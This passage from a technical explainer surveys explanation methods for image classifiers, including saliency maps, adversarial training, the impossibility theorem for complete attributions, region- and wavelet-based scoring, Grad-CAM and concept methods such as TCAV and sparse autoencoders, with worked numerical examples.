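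Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image datasets contain many such patterns. They call them *non-robust features*, using "feature" for any number computed from an image rather than for a single input value. With class labels y of +1 and −1, a pattern p is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y × p(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above 0.

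It is *robustly* useful if some agreement remains after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min over δ of y × p(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above 0.

The static detector is useful but not robust. An adversary who may change each pixel by 0.02 can lower p by about 1,004, from +502 to −502. Changes like this, which are too small to see but alter a classifier's answer, produce *adversarial examples*.

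To test whether real networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10 and picked a random new class for each. They changed each image's pixels imperceptibly until an existing classifier assigned it to the new class, then relabelled it to match. To a person, the new training set would show dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". But a new network trained on these apparently wrong labels achieved good accuracy on the original test images with their correct labels. It can only have learned to do this from the invisible changes, so those changes must contain information about the real classes.

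Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which impose a human idea of what an explanation should look like, including SmoothGrad, hide patterns that the model uses to make predictions. If they are right, a tidier heatmap may be less faithful to the model. They conclude that explanations cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people unless the way models are trained also changes.

Other researchers dispute how strange or useful these patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust patterns look meaningless alone but are entangled with patterns people recognise, and may be more interpretable than they appear. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust patterns should count as useful features. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit such patterns.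 The relabelling experiment is good evidence that networks can learn from signals people can't see, but it doesn't establish that the speckle in any particular heatmap is one of those signals.

### Why adversarially trained networks give cleaner maps

Adversarial training changes each training image in the most damaging way allowed and teaches the network to classify the result correctly. Networks trained this way have much cleaner gradient maps, even though the formula for the map is the same. Much of the speckle must therefore come from the function that ordinary training produces.

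*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are also the most useful for telling classes apart. On photographs of house numbers, robust networks beat ordinary ones by roughly 10 to 30% on its measure when the cut-off was 10% of the pixels. The speckle in ordinary maps could still be meaningful, because a ranking of pixels can't reveal a pattern spread evenly over the image. In the static detector, every pixel has a gradient of the same size, so the top-ranked pixels are no more useful than the rest.

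Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, explain why the maps become sparse, with most values near zero. In the usual form of adversarial training, the adversary may change every pixel by up to ε. If the model is roughly linear over such small changes, the adversary does best by moving each pixel in its most harmful direction, which changes the score by

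ε × Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ|.

To resist the adversary, a model must therefore keep the sum of its absolute gradients small. A model with 100 gradients of 0.1 has a sum of 10, while a model with one gradient of 1 and 99 zeros has a sum of 1. Both gradient vectors have the same Euclidean length, but the adversary can do ten times as much damage to the first model, so training favours the second.

Lunk and colleagues prove their theorem for two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained with a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain losses. In the limit of large networks, plentiful data and ever smaller attacks, this training selects one of the most accurate classifiers, chosen to minimise a combination of this gradient sum and the model's complexity. Their experiments on deeper networks (ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet) agree with the theory. Training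 with attacks made the gradients sparser even when the attacks were small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Limiting the Euclidean length of the whole change during training, instead of the change to each pixel, did not make the gradient sparser on a measure that ignores its overall size. This suggests that the sparsity comes from the kind of attack used in training, so a sparse map alone is not evidence that the network has learned to recognise ears. In the 2021 tests, both kinds of robust network had more informative gradients, so a map can apparently become more informative without becoming sparser.

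Adversarial training also has drawbacks. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The results below are for plain gradient maps. Concentration is a Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and near 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the logits.

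| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → adversarial | Concentration | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 |

On Imagenette, which has the most realistic photographs of the three datasets, the network lost 25 percentage points of accuracy with almost no gain in concentration. Smoothing an inner layer during adversarial training reduced the instability on all three, but it lowered accuracy on Imagenette further, to 66.6%.

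Retraining also changes the model, so a clean map of the robust network doesn't explain the original one. A hospital that wants to understand the classifier it already uses still has only the noisy map. That map could contain real patterns, meaningless fluctuations or both, and a viewer can't tell which by looking at it.

### The impossibility theorem

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's family of Shapley value methods, don't rely on the slope at a single point. Both are *complete*, meaning their attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that completeness makes them unreliable for many of the questions people use them to answer.

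Their theorem covers every method that is complete and also *linear* in the following sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions of single features,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d),

then the attribution to feature j is the same as if fⱼ were the whole model.

Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to decide between two claims about a model, such as "brightening this pixel raises the score" and "brightening it lowers the score". She may use any decision rule, including a randomised one. Her *specificity* is the probability that she keeps the first claim when it is true, and her *sensitivity* is the probability that she rejects it when the second claim is true. Each is the lowest such probability across all models that satisfy the true claim.

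Someone who ignores the attribution and rejects the first claim with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues call this random guessing. Their theorem states that for any complete and linear method and any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Three models that depend only on the brightness of one pixel show why. The pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is black, and each model's output runs in straight lines between the values given:

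| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.6 | At 0.8 | At 1 | Attribution | Effect of brightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Rises |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Falls |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Rises |

Linearity lets us consider this pixel alone, and completeness then fixes its attribution at f(0.8) − f(0). A and B have the same attribution but respond to brightening in opposite ways. A and C behave identically from 0.6 upwards, yet C's attribution is 0. We can give the pixel any attribution by changing the model only far from the input, which leaves the model's behaviour near the input unchanged. The proof requires only that the baseline lie outside this neighbourhood of the input and that the class of models include such bent lines, as ReLU networks of moderate size do. The proof also extends to groups of features, so scoring regions instead of pixels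 doesn't avoid the problem.

People do draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Model C is a counterexample to that inference.

### How much the theorem rules out

A worst case over all possible models may not be typical of the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average for a very simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of the models.

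They also ran experiments on eight datasets. Five were tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output. This gave correct answers to two questions: whether raising the feature raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it.

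SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. On some tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data are simpler, so that the gradient at one point still describes how the model behaves further away.

The image experiments are less damaging than they sound because they test changes to single pixels, and few people want to know what happens if one pixel gets 10% brighter. For SHAP, the program also hid pixels in groups, so its scores were not precise measurements of individual pixels. The results do show that a pixel's score does not reliably predict the effect of changing that pixel.

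The theorem does not rule out using the gradient for sufficiently small changes to the input. If a model has a gradient at x, a test based on it always distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one within a small enough neighbourhood of x, while complete and linear methods can still fail there. How small the neighbourhood has to be depends on the model, and in a network with shattered gradients it might be too small to be useful.

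Someone with a definite question can also query the model directly. Suppose the score can't change faster than the pixel's value, and an auditor wants to know whether changing the pixel by up to 0.05 can move the score by 0.01. She tries n random values in that range and looks for a change that large. Bilodeau and colleagues give the probability of detecting a sensitive model as

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

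where ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L, the steepest possible slope, is 1. Five queries give 92%, with no false alarms. For a watermark of ten pixels that can vary independently, they estimate about 20,000 queries, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. An auditor who only needs to know what happens when the whole watermark disappears can test that with a single edited image.

### Which problems tables share

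When features are named columns, knowing where a high score falls is largely enough to know what the model used. A high score for "systolic blood pressure" identifies the measurement, though it doesn't show whether the model uses a threshold or a steady slope. Columns can interact just as pixels do, but the 79 features in the mortality table from the first section form 3,081 pairs, each with a name such as "age and blood pressure". A 224 by 224 image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, none of which has such a name.

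Duplicated information can do more harm in a table than in an image. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a commercial model that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses only those two can produce scores that race helps to predict. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond such correlations. A heatmap looks much the same if credit moves from one pixel to its neighbour, but whether credit goes to race or to criminal history could decide a court case.

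The limits on what an attribution can reveal apply fully to tabular data, the only kind that Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) use in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with the set of functions that the model might be, given its prediction for one example and what is already known about it. An explanation rules some of these out. They call an explanation *informative* only if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions could fit random labels.

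By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all we know is that the model is differentiable, because a differentiable function can have a given slope at one point and do almost anything a short distance away. This doesn't contradict the success of gradients in the last section, which depended on choosing a small enough neighbourhood for each model. SHAP is likewise uninformative about decision trees in general.

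Both methods become informative if the model is simple enough, which means low slopes and curvature for gradients and shallow trees for SHAP. Günther and colleagues connect the condition for gradients to images, where robust networks tend to have more readable gradients, but leave the details to future work. Another remedy is to certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the example, not just at one point. The results of Günther and colleagues concern one explanation at a time, so they don't rule out learning about a complicated model by pooling many explanations, as Lundberg and colleagues did with medical records. But pooling requires features with a fixed meaning, which pixel positions lack.

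## Scoring regions, feature maps and frequencies instead of pixels

When single pixels mean nothing on their own, the simplest solution is to score larger units. LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients all divide credit for a prediction among units, which can be patches of fur, cells in one of the network's inner layers or bands of frequencies.

### Why a group's score is steadier

In the last section, three linear models gave the same output for two identical pixels, but the pixels' scores were (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (5, −4). If we score the two pixels together as one region, the region's score is 1 for all three models.

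In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) show a similar effect with Integrated Gradients. They built random functions of two pixels that output 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and at most 0.5 at the other points of a grid. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, since changing either one makes the output drop. Yet Integrated Gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of 0, because its path from black crosses parts of the function unrelated to the peak. Completeness fixes the sum of the two scores, whichever path is used.

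The same thing happened with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The pixel scores for "cat" were a mix of positive and negative, but they summed to a positive number in the box around the cat and a negative one in the box around the dog.

Scoring regions also avoids explanations that are correct but useless. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, show that an evenly spaced mask can hide 80% of an image's pixels and leave a classifier's performance about the same. The other 20% are enough for the prediction, but they amount to the whole image at a lower resolution, so they don't show which part mattered.

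### Superpixels decide part of the answer

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) ran LIME with its default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 variants. On a 224 by 224 image, each superpixel contains about 1,000 pixels on average, which all get the same score. LIME's default segmentation algorithm, quick shift, links each pixel to a nearby pixel in a denser cluster of similar colours. A common alternative, SLIC, starts from a regular grid of centres and assigns each pixel to the centre closest to it in position and colour. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats both steps.

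Neither algorithm uses the classifier. Suppose the dog logit falls by 6 if we hide the dog's ear, and nothing else in the photograph matters. The explanation then depends on the partition:

- If the ear has its own superpixel, that superpixel scores 6.
- If the ear shares a superpixel with a sofa of the same colour, the map highlights the sofa too.
- If the partition cuts the ear in half and the model can recognise it from either half, occlusion gives both halves 0.

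Region maps also tend to look sensible whatever the model does. Superpixels follow the outlines of objects, so even random scores would produce object-shaped patches.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on malaria images and found that LIME's explanations differed between them. According to *LIMEcraft* (2021), noise in the image can greatly change the sizes of the superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. LIMEcraft instead lets users draw the regions by hand. A dermatologist can then test a skin lesion as one unit, but she learns only about the regions she thinks to draw.

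Vandenhirtz and Vogt, on the other hand, found that the choice of segmentation algorithm was not important. This is probably because their classifier trains on images with some regions masked out, so it can adapt to the partition, whereas LIME, being post hoc, has to explain a model that is already trained.

Learned segmenters such as Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, outline whole objects and their parts, so they should separate the ear from the sofa more often. But they rely on a human idea of what counts as an object, and a classifier might be using something with no outline, such as the colour of the evening light.

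Superpixels don't have a fixed meaning across images either. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that even their number depends on the image as well as the algorithm. Superpixel 12 might be an ear in one photograph and sky in the next, so we can't average its score over many photographs.

### Overlapping regions and smaller explanations

XRAI reduces the dependence on any one partition by segmenting the image six times, from fine to coarse. It computes Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, so that neither dark nor bright pixels lose their credit, and then adds segments one at a time. At each step it picks the segment s with the largest

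gₛ = (sum of the attributions in s that are not yet in the mask) / (area of s not yet in the mask).

For example, if a head covers 1,000 pixels with a total attribution of 4, its density is 0.004. If the eye covers 100 of those pixels and has an attribution of 1, its density is 0.01, so the eye enters the mask first. The rest of the head then has a density of 3/900, or about 0.0033. The method ranks segments by the order in which they enter the mask.

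Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this by starting from a blurred photograph and sharpening the top-ranked areas first. They plotted the classifier's accuracy against the compressed size of the image file. They chose file size over area because measuring by area would penalise connected regions, so their test favours regions more than some alternatives do. For a ResNet-50, the area under this curve was 0.728 for XRAI and 0.579 for Integrated Gradients with the same two baselines, so grouping the pixels made a large difference. Grad-CAM, described below, scored 0.727.

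Alkhatib and Lowry compared pixels and superpixels more directly. They used held-out images to set a threshold on the attribution scores, aiming for the part of the image above the threshold to preserve the model's prediction 95% of the time. The pixel version keeps every pixel above the threshold. The superpixel version keeps every superpixel that contains enough such pixels. With scores from FastSHAP, they obtained:

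| Dataset | Area kept: pixels | Area kept: superpixels | Predictions preserved: pixels | Predictions preserved: superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 30.2% | 24.4% | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 37.4% | 36.7% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 99.6% | 94.8% | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 82.3% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 90.5% |

Superpixels came closer to the 95% target on all five datasets. Pixels kept a much smaller area of the dog and cat images, but missed the target by six percentage points. On the flowers, both versions kept nearly the whole image, so neither explained much. Some of the superpixels' advantage may come from the classifier rather than from better explanations, because isolated pixels on a blank background look less like a photograph than whole patches do.

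### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network has larger units of its own. Each channel of an inner layer responds to some pattern, and its responses across the image form a grid called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, build their heatmap from the last convolutional layer, where the channels tend to respond to things like object parts but the grid still records where they are. The method has four steps:

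1. Run the network on the image and record the feature map Aᵏ of every channel k.
2. Compute the gradient of the class logit y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
3. Average these gradients over the Z cells of each map to get one weight per channel: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ).

Take a layer with two channels and a 2 by 2 grid:

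| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel one, weight 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel two, weight −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After ReLU | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap is bright at the top left and blank elsewhere. Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only evidence in favour of the class, and because the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object without it.

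Some networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. For these networks, the values in the map before the ReLU add up to the logit, apart from a constant. In the example, they add up to 0, so the evidence for the class and the evidence against it cancel out, but the ReLU removes the evidence against it from the final map.

In such networks, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, so averaging it loses nothing. In other networks, averaging can mislead. Suppose channel one's gradients are −0.2 at the top left and 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 in the other cells. The average is still 0.5, so the top left still lights up, although a stronger response there would lower the logit. Bau remarks that the averaging rule has no simple theoretical justification beyond working well in practice.

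Grad-CAM's heatmaps are coarse. For a 224 by 224 image, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 7 by 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so the heatmap contains only 49 scores. Each cell can also respond to pixels far outside its own square. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps were much worse at distinguishing classes. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tended to highlight the area between objects when a picture contained several.

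Grad-CAM generalises an earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only on networks that end with the averaging step. Rebuilding and retraining VGG-16 to fit CAM raised its classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%, while Grad-CAM leaves the model alone. Later variants change how the maps are weighted or combined:

- *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. This adds detail such as a cat's stripes, but also brings in the faults of guided backpropagation.
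- *Grad-CAM++* weights the cells of a channel individually, to cope better with several objects of the same class.
- *LayerCAM* multiplies each cell by its own gradient if that is positive, which makes earlier layers more usable.
- *Score-CAM* does without gradients. It uses each feature map as a mask over the image and takes the resulting score as the weight. For the last layer of a ResNet-50, this takes 2,048 extra runs.

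### Searching from large regions to small ones

Another approach starts with large regions and divides only those that matter. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, call their version h-Shap. It cuts the image into quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values, which takes 16 runs of the model because four regions have 16 subsets. It discards any quadrant whose value is below a threshold and repeats the process on the others, down to a chosen minimum size.

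If k of an image's n smallest squares matter, h-Shap needs at most 16 × k × log₄ n runs of the model. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 squares of 32 by 32 pixels. If only one matters, the search takes at most 16 × 5 = 80 runs, whereas computing the Shapley values directly would take 2 to the power 1,024.

h-Shap relies on the strong assumption that the model classifies an image as positive whenever at least one part of it contains the target. For example, a blood smear is infected if it contains a single infected cell. Under this assumption, all relevant squares have equal Shapley values, and h-Shap finds them exactly. In tests on malaria smears, traffic lights and artificial images, it was 10 to 100 times faster than the other Shapley-based methods and more accurate. But when Teneggi and colleagues reduced the squares to 5 by 5 pixels, the map of a malaria cell failed because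 the model couldn't recognise such a small piece.

The assumption also fails for a model that responds only when an eye appears in one quadrant and an ear in another. When h-Shap searches inside a quadrant, it hides the rest of the image, so the model would not respond to either part alone.

PartitionSHAP avoids this by using *Owen values*, a version of Shapley values for regions that belong to groups. While it scores the regions within one group, every other group is entirely visible or entirely hidden. With 16 regions in four groups of four, this reduces the number of sets from 65,536 to at most 512. ShapBPT also uses Owen values, but builds its groups from the image's content, so they can follow the edges of objects. In both methods, the grouping affects the scores.

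### Wavelet Find-and-Refine

Danese and colleagues designed their 2026 method, Wavelet Find-and-Refine (WaFR), for very large images. It first divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid, replaces each square in turn with a coarse, blocky version of itself and records how much the logit changes. It then splits every square whose effect is more than a quarter of the largest effect at that level, and repeats the test on the smaller squares. It stops at squares 8 pixels wide on ordinary images, and at the 224-pixel tiles that the slide classifier uses on microscope slides.

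WaFR then runs the model on 127 random masks and fits a regression to rank the areas that the search did not refine. If one square per level needs splitting, the search takes 17 + 4 × 7 = 45 runs for an image 4,096 pixels wide, which brings the total to 172. Doubling the width adds four runs.

On whole slides, WaFR needed a median of 176 runs. The table uses the same accuracy measure as the earlier comparison of perturbation methods on tumour slides, the patch-level AUROC:

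| Method | Accuracy, tumour slides | Runs for one slide | Seconds for one slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartitionSHAP | 0.736 | 500 | 2.4 |
| HSIC | 0.797 | 4,096 | 766 |
| h-Shap | 0.922 | 27,968 | 255 |
| WaFR | 0.949 | 458 | 6.3 |

HSIC measures the statistical dependence between the masks and the model's output. WaFR's clearest advantage over h-Shap is speed, since its lead in accuracy is not statistically significant. Grad-CAM located the tumours better than WaFR, but it needs access to the network's inner layers. Sobol, which measures how much of the output's variation each region causes, was more accurate than WaFR on smaller crops from the slides (0.752 against 0.684).

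Most of WaFR's precision on large images comes from the search. In artificial images with one known target, its top-ranked pixel was inside the target 99.7% of the time with the search and 66.5% without it. The wavelets in its name are patterns that the regression uses to describe large areas compactly, and removing them made almost no difference on large images. The search is slower when the evidence is scattered, and with 16 targets in an image 1,024 pixels wide, WaFR needed 585 runs instead of 178.

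### Wavelets as the units

Explanation methods can also score wavelets. The simplest kind, Haar wavelets, describe a signal by its average and a series of differences. For example, four pixels with the values 8, 6, 2 and 4 have an average of 5. The left pair averages 7, which is 2 above the overall average, and the right pair averages 3, which is 2 below it. In the left pair, the first pixel is 1 above the pair's average and the second is 1 below. In the right pair, the order is reversed. The numbers 5, 2, 1 and −1 therefore contain the same information as the pixels. Setting the last two to zero gives 7, 7, 3 and 3, which keeps the coarse shape and removes the fine detail.

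Danese and colleagues mention several methods that work on wavelet coefficients. CartoonX looks for a small set of wavelets that preserves the prediction and draws the image they produce, which resembles a cartoon because it lacks texture that the prediction doesn't need. ShearletX does the same with patterns that also have a direction. WCAM changes groups of wavelets and estimates how much of the variation in the model's output each group causes.

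Scoring these units can reveal something that a pixel heatmap misses. The static detector from the last section gives every pixel a gradient of the same size, so its gradient map has no structure. But random static spreads its energy evenly over all the wavelets, and three quarters of a picture's wavelets belong to the finest scale. Scoring by scale would therefore show that the detector relies mostly on very fine detail, although that detail would still mean nothing to a person.

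### Signals that people can't read at all

People can recognise a photograph as a whole, but hardly anyone can read speech from a plotted sound wave. Ten seconds of speech at 16,000 samples per second is 160,000 numbers, about as many as in an image. A heatmap over the samples shows which milliseconds mattered. The user can play those milliseconds of speech, but listening helps much less when the recording is of a machine's vibrations.

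The usual remedy is to describe the signal by its frequencies. The Fourier transform rewrites N samples x as N numbers c, which give the strength and timing of waves of different frequencies. Because the transform is reversible, we can write x = Wc for a fixed matrix W and explain the function f(Wc) instead of f(x). This adds one matrix multiplication before the model, so the predictions stay the same and all the attribution methods still apply. Integrated Gradients attributions also add up to the same total if we transform the baseline too.

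Frequencies have a more stable meaning than samples. If we shift the signal 1, −1, 1, −1 by one step, every sample changes sign, but the signal's frequency and strength stay the same. Suppose a damaged bearing knocks 120 times a second. Credit for the prediction "faulty" may be spread over thousands of samples, but much of it could fall on 120 Hz and its multiples, which an engineer can compare with the known speed of the bearing. Since 120 Hz means the same in every recording, she can also average its score over many machines, as with a column such as age in a table.

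However, frequencies are a bad unit for brief events, because a single click contains nearly all of them. A spectrogram is a compromise that shows the frequencies in each short window of time. A 25-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 40 Hz apart, and a 100-millisecond window can separate frequencies about 10 Hz apart but locates events less precisely in time. The choice of window length affects the explanation much as the choice of superpixels does.

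Neither regions nor frequencies help with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that another network has computed, because their entries have no natural order. The individual entries are also arbitrary. For example, with the embedding (2, 0) and the weights (1, 1), gradient times input gives the first entry a score of 2 and the second 0. If we rotate both lists by 45 degrees, the embedding becomes (√2, √2) and the weights (0, √2). The output is still 2, but the first entry now scores 0 and the second 2.

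A better approach is to trace the scores back to whatever the embedding describes. The slide classifier in the WaFR tests works on embeddings of tiles, but Danese and colleagues change a tile's pixels and score the whole tile. This works only if the original input is still available.

### What larger units leave open

Scoring regions instead of pixels reduces noise and computation, and it prevents arbitrary splits of credit between neighbouring pixels. The scores still mostly show where the evidence is, not what it is. The last section's two stripe detectors, V and H, give the same output for every partly greyed version of a checkerboard, so they also get the same region scores. Scoring wavelets doesn't separate the models on this image either, because a single diagonal wavelet contains all the checkerboard's contrast, and removing it leaves a plain grey patch, just as greying every pixel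 does.

Each channel Grad-CAM uses responds to its own pattern, but Grad-CAM makes its heatmap from a weighted sum of the channels. If one channel responds to ears and another to fur in the same cell, a viewer can't tell from the heatmap which of the two the prediction depended on.

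## Explaining a decision with concepts found inside the network

Concept methods search the activations of an inner layer for patterns that match things people have words for. They score each pattern separately, whereas Grad-CAM adds them together. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) use "concept" loosely for any notion people can describe in ordinary language, including "ear", "fluffy" and "sunny".

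### A direction that stands for "striped"

Kim and colleagues call their method TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. The user picks a concept, a class and an inner layer, and the method then takes five steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Some of the experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations for each picture as a list of numbers, a.
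3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of lists. The vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept direction.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move along v. If h is the part of the network that turns a into the zebra logit, this is S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.
5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. This is the TCAV score.

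Suppose the layer has two units. Striped pictures have average activations of (5, 4) and random pictures (1, 1). If both sets are equally spread in every direction, the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the averages. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0.6). Four zebra photographs then give:

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
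| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score measures how often a step towards "striped" raises the logit, not by how much, so it would still be 0.75 if every gradient were a hundred times smaller.

TCAV distinguishes between the stripe detectors V and H, which got identical scores from every attribution method on the checkerboard. Suppose each model has one inner unit that holds its output. In V, that unit is 2 for vertical stripes, 0 for horizontal stripes and 1 on average for random black and white patches. The direction for "vertical stripes" is therefore +1 and the direction for "horizontal stripes" is −1. Raising the unit always raises the logit, so for V the checkerboard gets S = 1 for vertical stripes and −1 for horizontal ones. For H the signs are reversed. TCAV gets the extra information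 from its example pictures, which contain patterns that don't appear in any greyed-out checkerboard.

On two widely used image classifiers, TCAV showed that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These results are unsurprising, but they describe whole classes, which a collection of heatmaps doesn't do.

### Testing against chance

Any two sets of pictures produce a direction, even two random sets. A meaningless direction can still get an extreme score. In a network that ends by averaging its feature maps and taking a weighted sum, the gradient at the last convolutional layer is the same for every picture, so every direction there scores exactly 0 or 1.

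Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. A meaningless direction should raise the logit in some runs and lower it in others. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard the concept if it doesn't.

With 500 runs, this test is easy to pass. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. A significant concept may therefore still be unimportant, so readers need to know its score as well as whether it passed. The striped pictures also stay the same in every run, so if they all happen to show fabric, the direction may stand for fabric rather than stripes, and the test won't reveal it.

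TCAV has a variant for concepts that resemble each other. To study stripes rather than texture in general, for example, the user replaces the random pictures with pictures of dots and meshes.

### Finding concepts without naming them first

TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to try. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from the network's channels and looks for a name for each. It uses a collection of pictures called Broden, in which people have labelled over 1,190 objects, parts, materials, colours and scenes. For every channel and concept, it compares the area where the channel responds strongly with the area that people labelled:

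overlap = (area in both) / (area in either).

If a channel responds to 400 pixels, the label "dog" covers 600, and 200 pixels are in both, the overlap is the 200 shared pixels divided by the 800 in either area, or 0.25. The usual threshold for naming a channel is 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their pixels. Lee and colleagues add that a single channel can be too simple a unit, because networks spread information over many channels.

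Other methods don't use the labels. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) traces their development. ACE, from 2019, cuts the photographs of a class into segments at several scales, runs each segment through the network and clusters the activations. One cluster might contain car tyres and another headlights. TCAV then ranks the clusters by importance. The space around each segment still has to be filled with something, so ACE also has the problem of fill values.

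Clustering also assigns each segment to a single concept, although a patch of a dog's head may contain both ear and fur. ICE and CRAFT instead use *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which writes every list of activations as a sum of a few shared directions, each in a positive or zero amount. For example, with the directions (1, 1, 0) for "ear" and (0, 1, 2) for "fur",

(3, 5, 4) = 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 2).

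The factorisation represents an image patch as a mixture of concepts, such as three parts ear and two parts fur. CRAFT repeats the factorisation in other layers to split concepts into smaller ones, and ranks them by how much changing their amounts affects the output. The factorisation requires non-negative activations. Vision transformers have negative ones, so Kumar and Ahuja couldn't apply ICE or CRAFT to theirs.

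A *sparse autoencoder* learns a much longer list of directions for a whole layer at once. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns the activations a into a longer list z, and the decoder rebuilds a from z:

z = ReLU(Ea + b), â = Dz + c.

Training commonly minimises the squared difference between a and â plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so a few active directions, each a column of D, describe each input. z has more entries than a because networks appear to store more concepts than they have units, as overlapping patterns. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) use an autoencoder with 32,768 entries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Researchers call the entries of z features, though they are not input variables. Most of this work concerns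 language models, but Kumar and Ahuja cite several recent attempts on image models.

None of these methods names the entries it finds, so a person or another model has to suggest a name for each entry based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that these inputs show when an entry is active, but not how it affects the output.

### Joining the concept to a place

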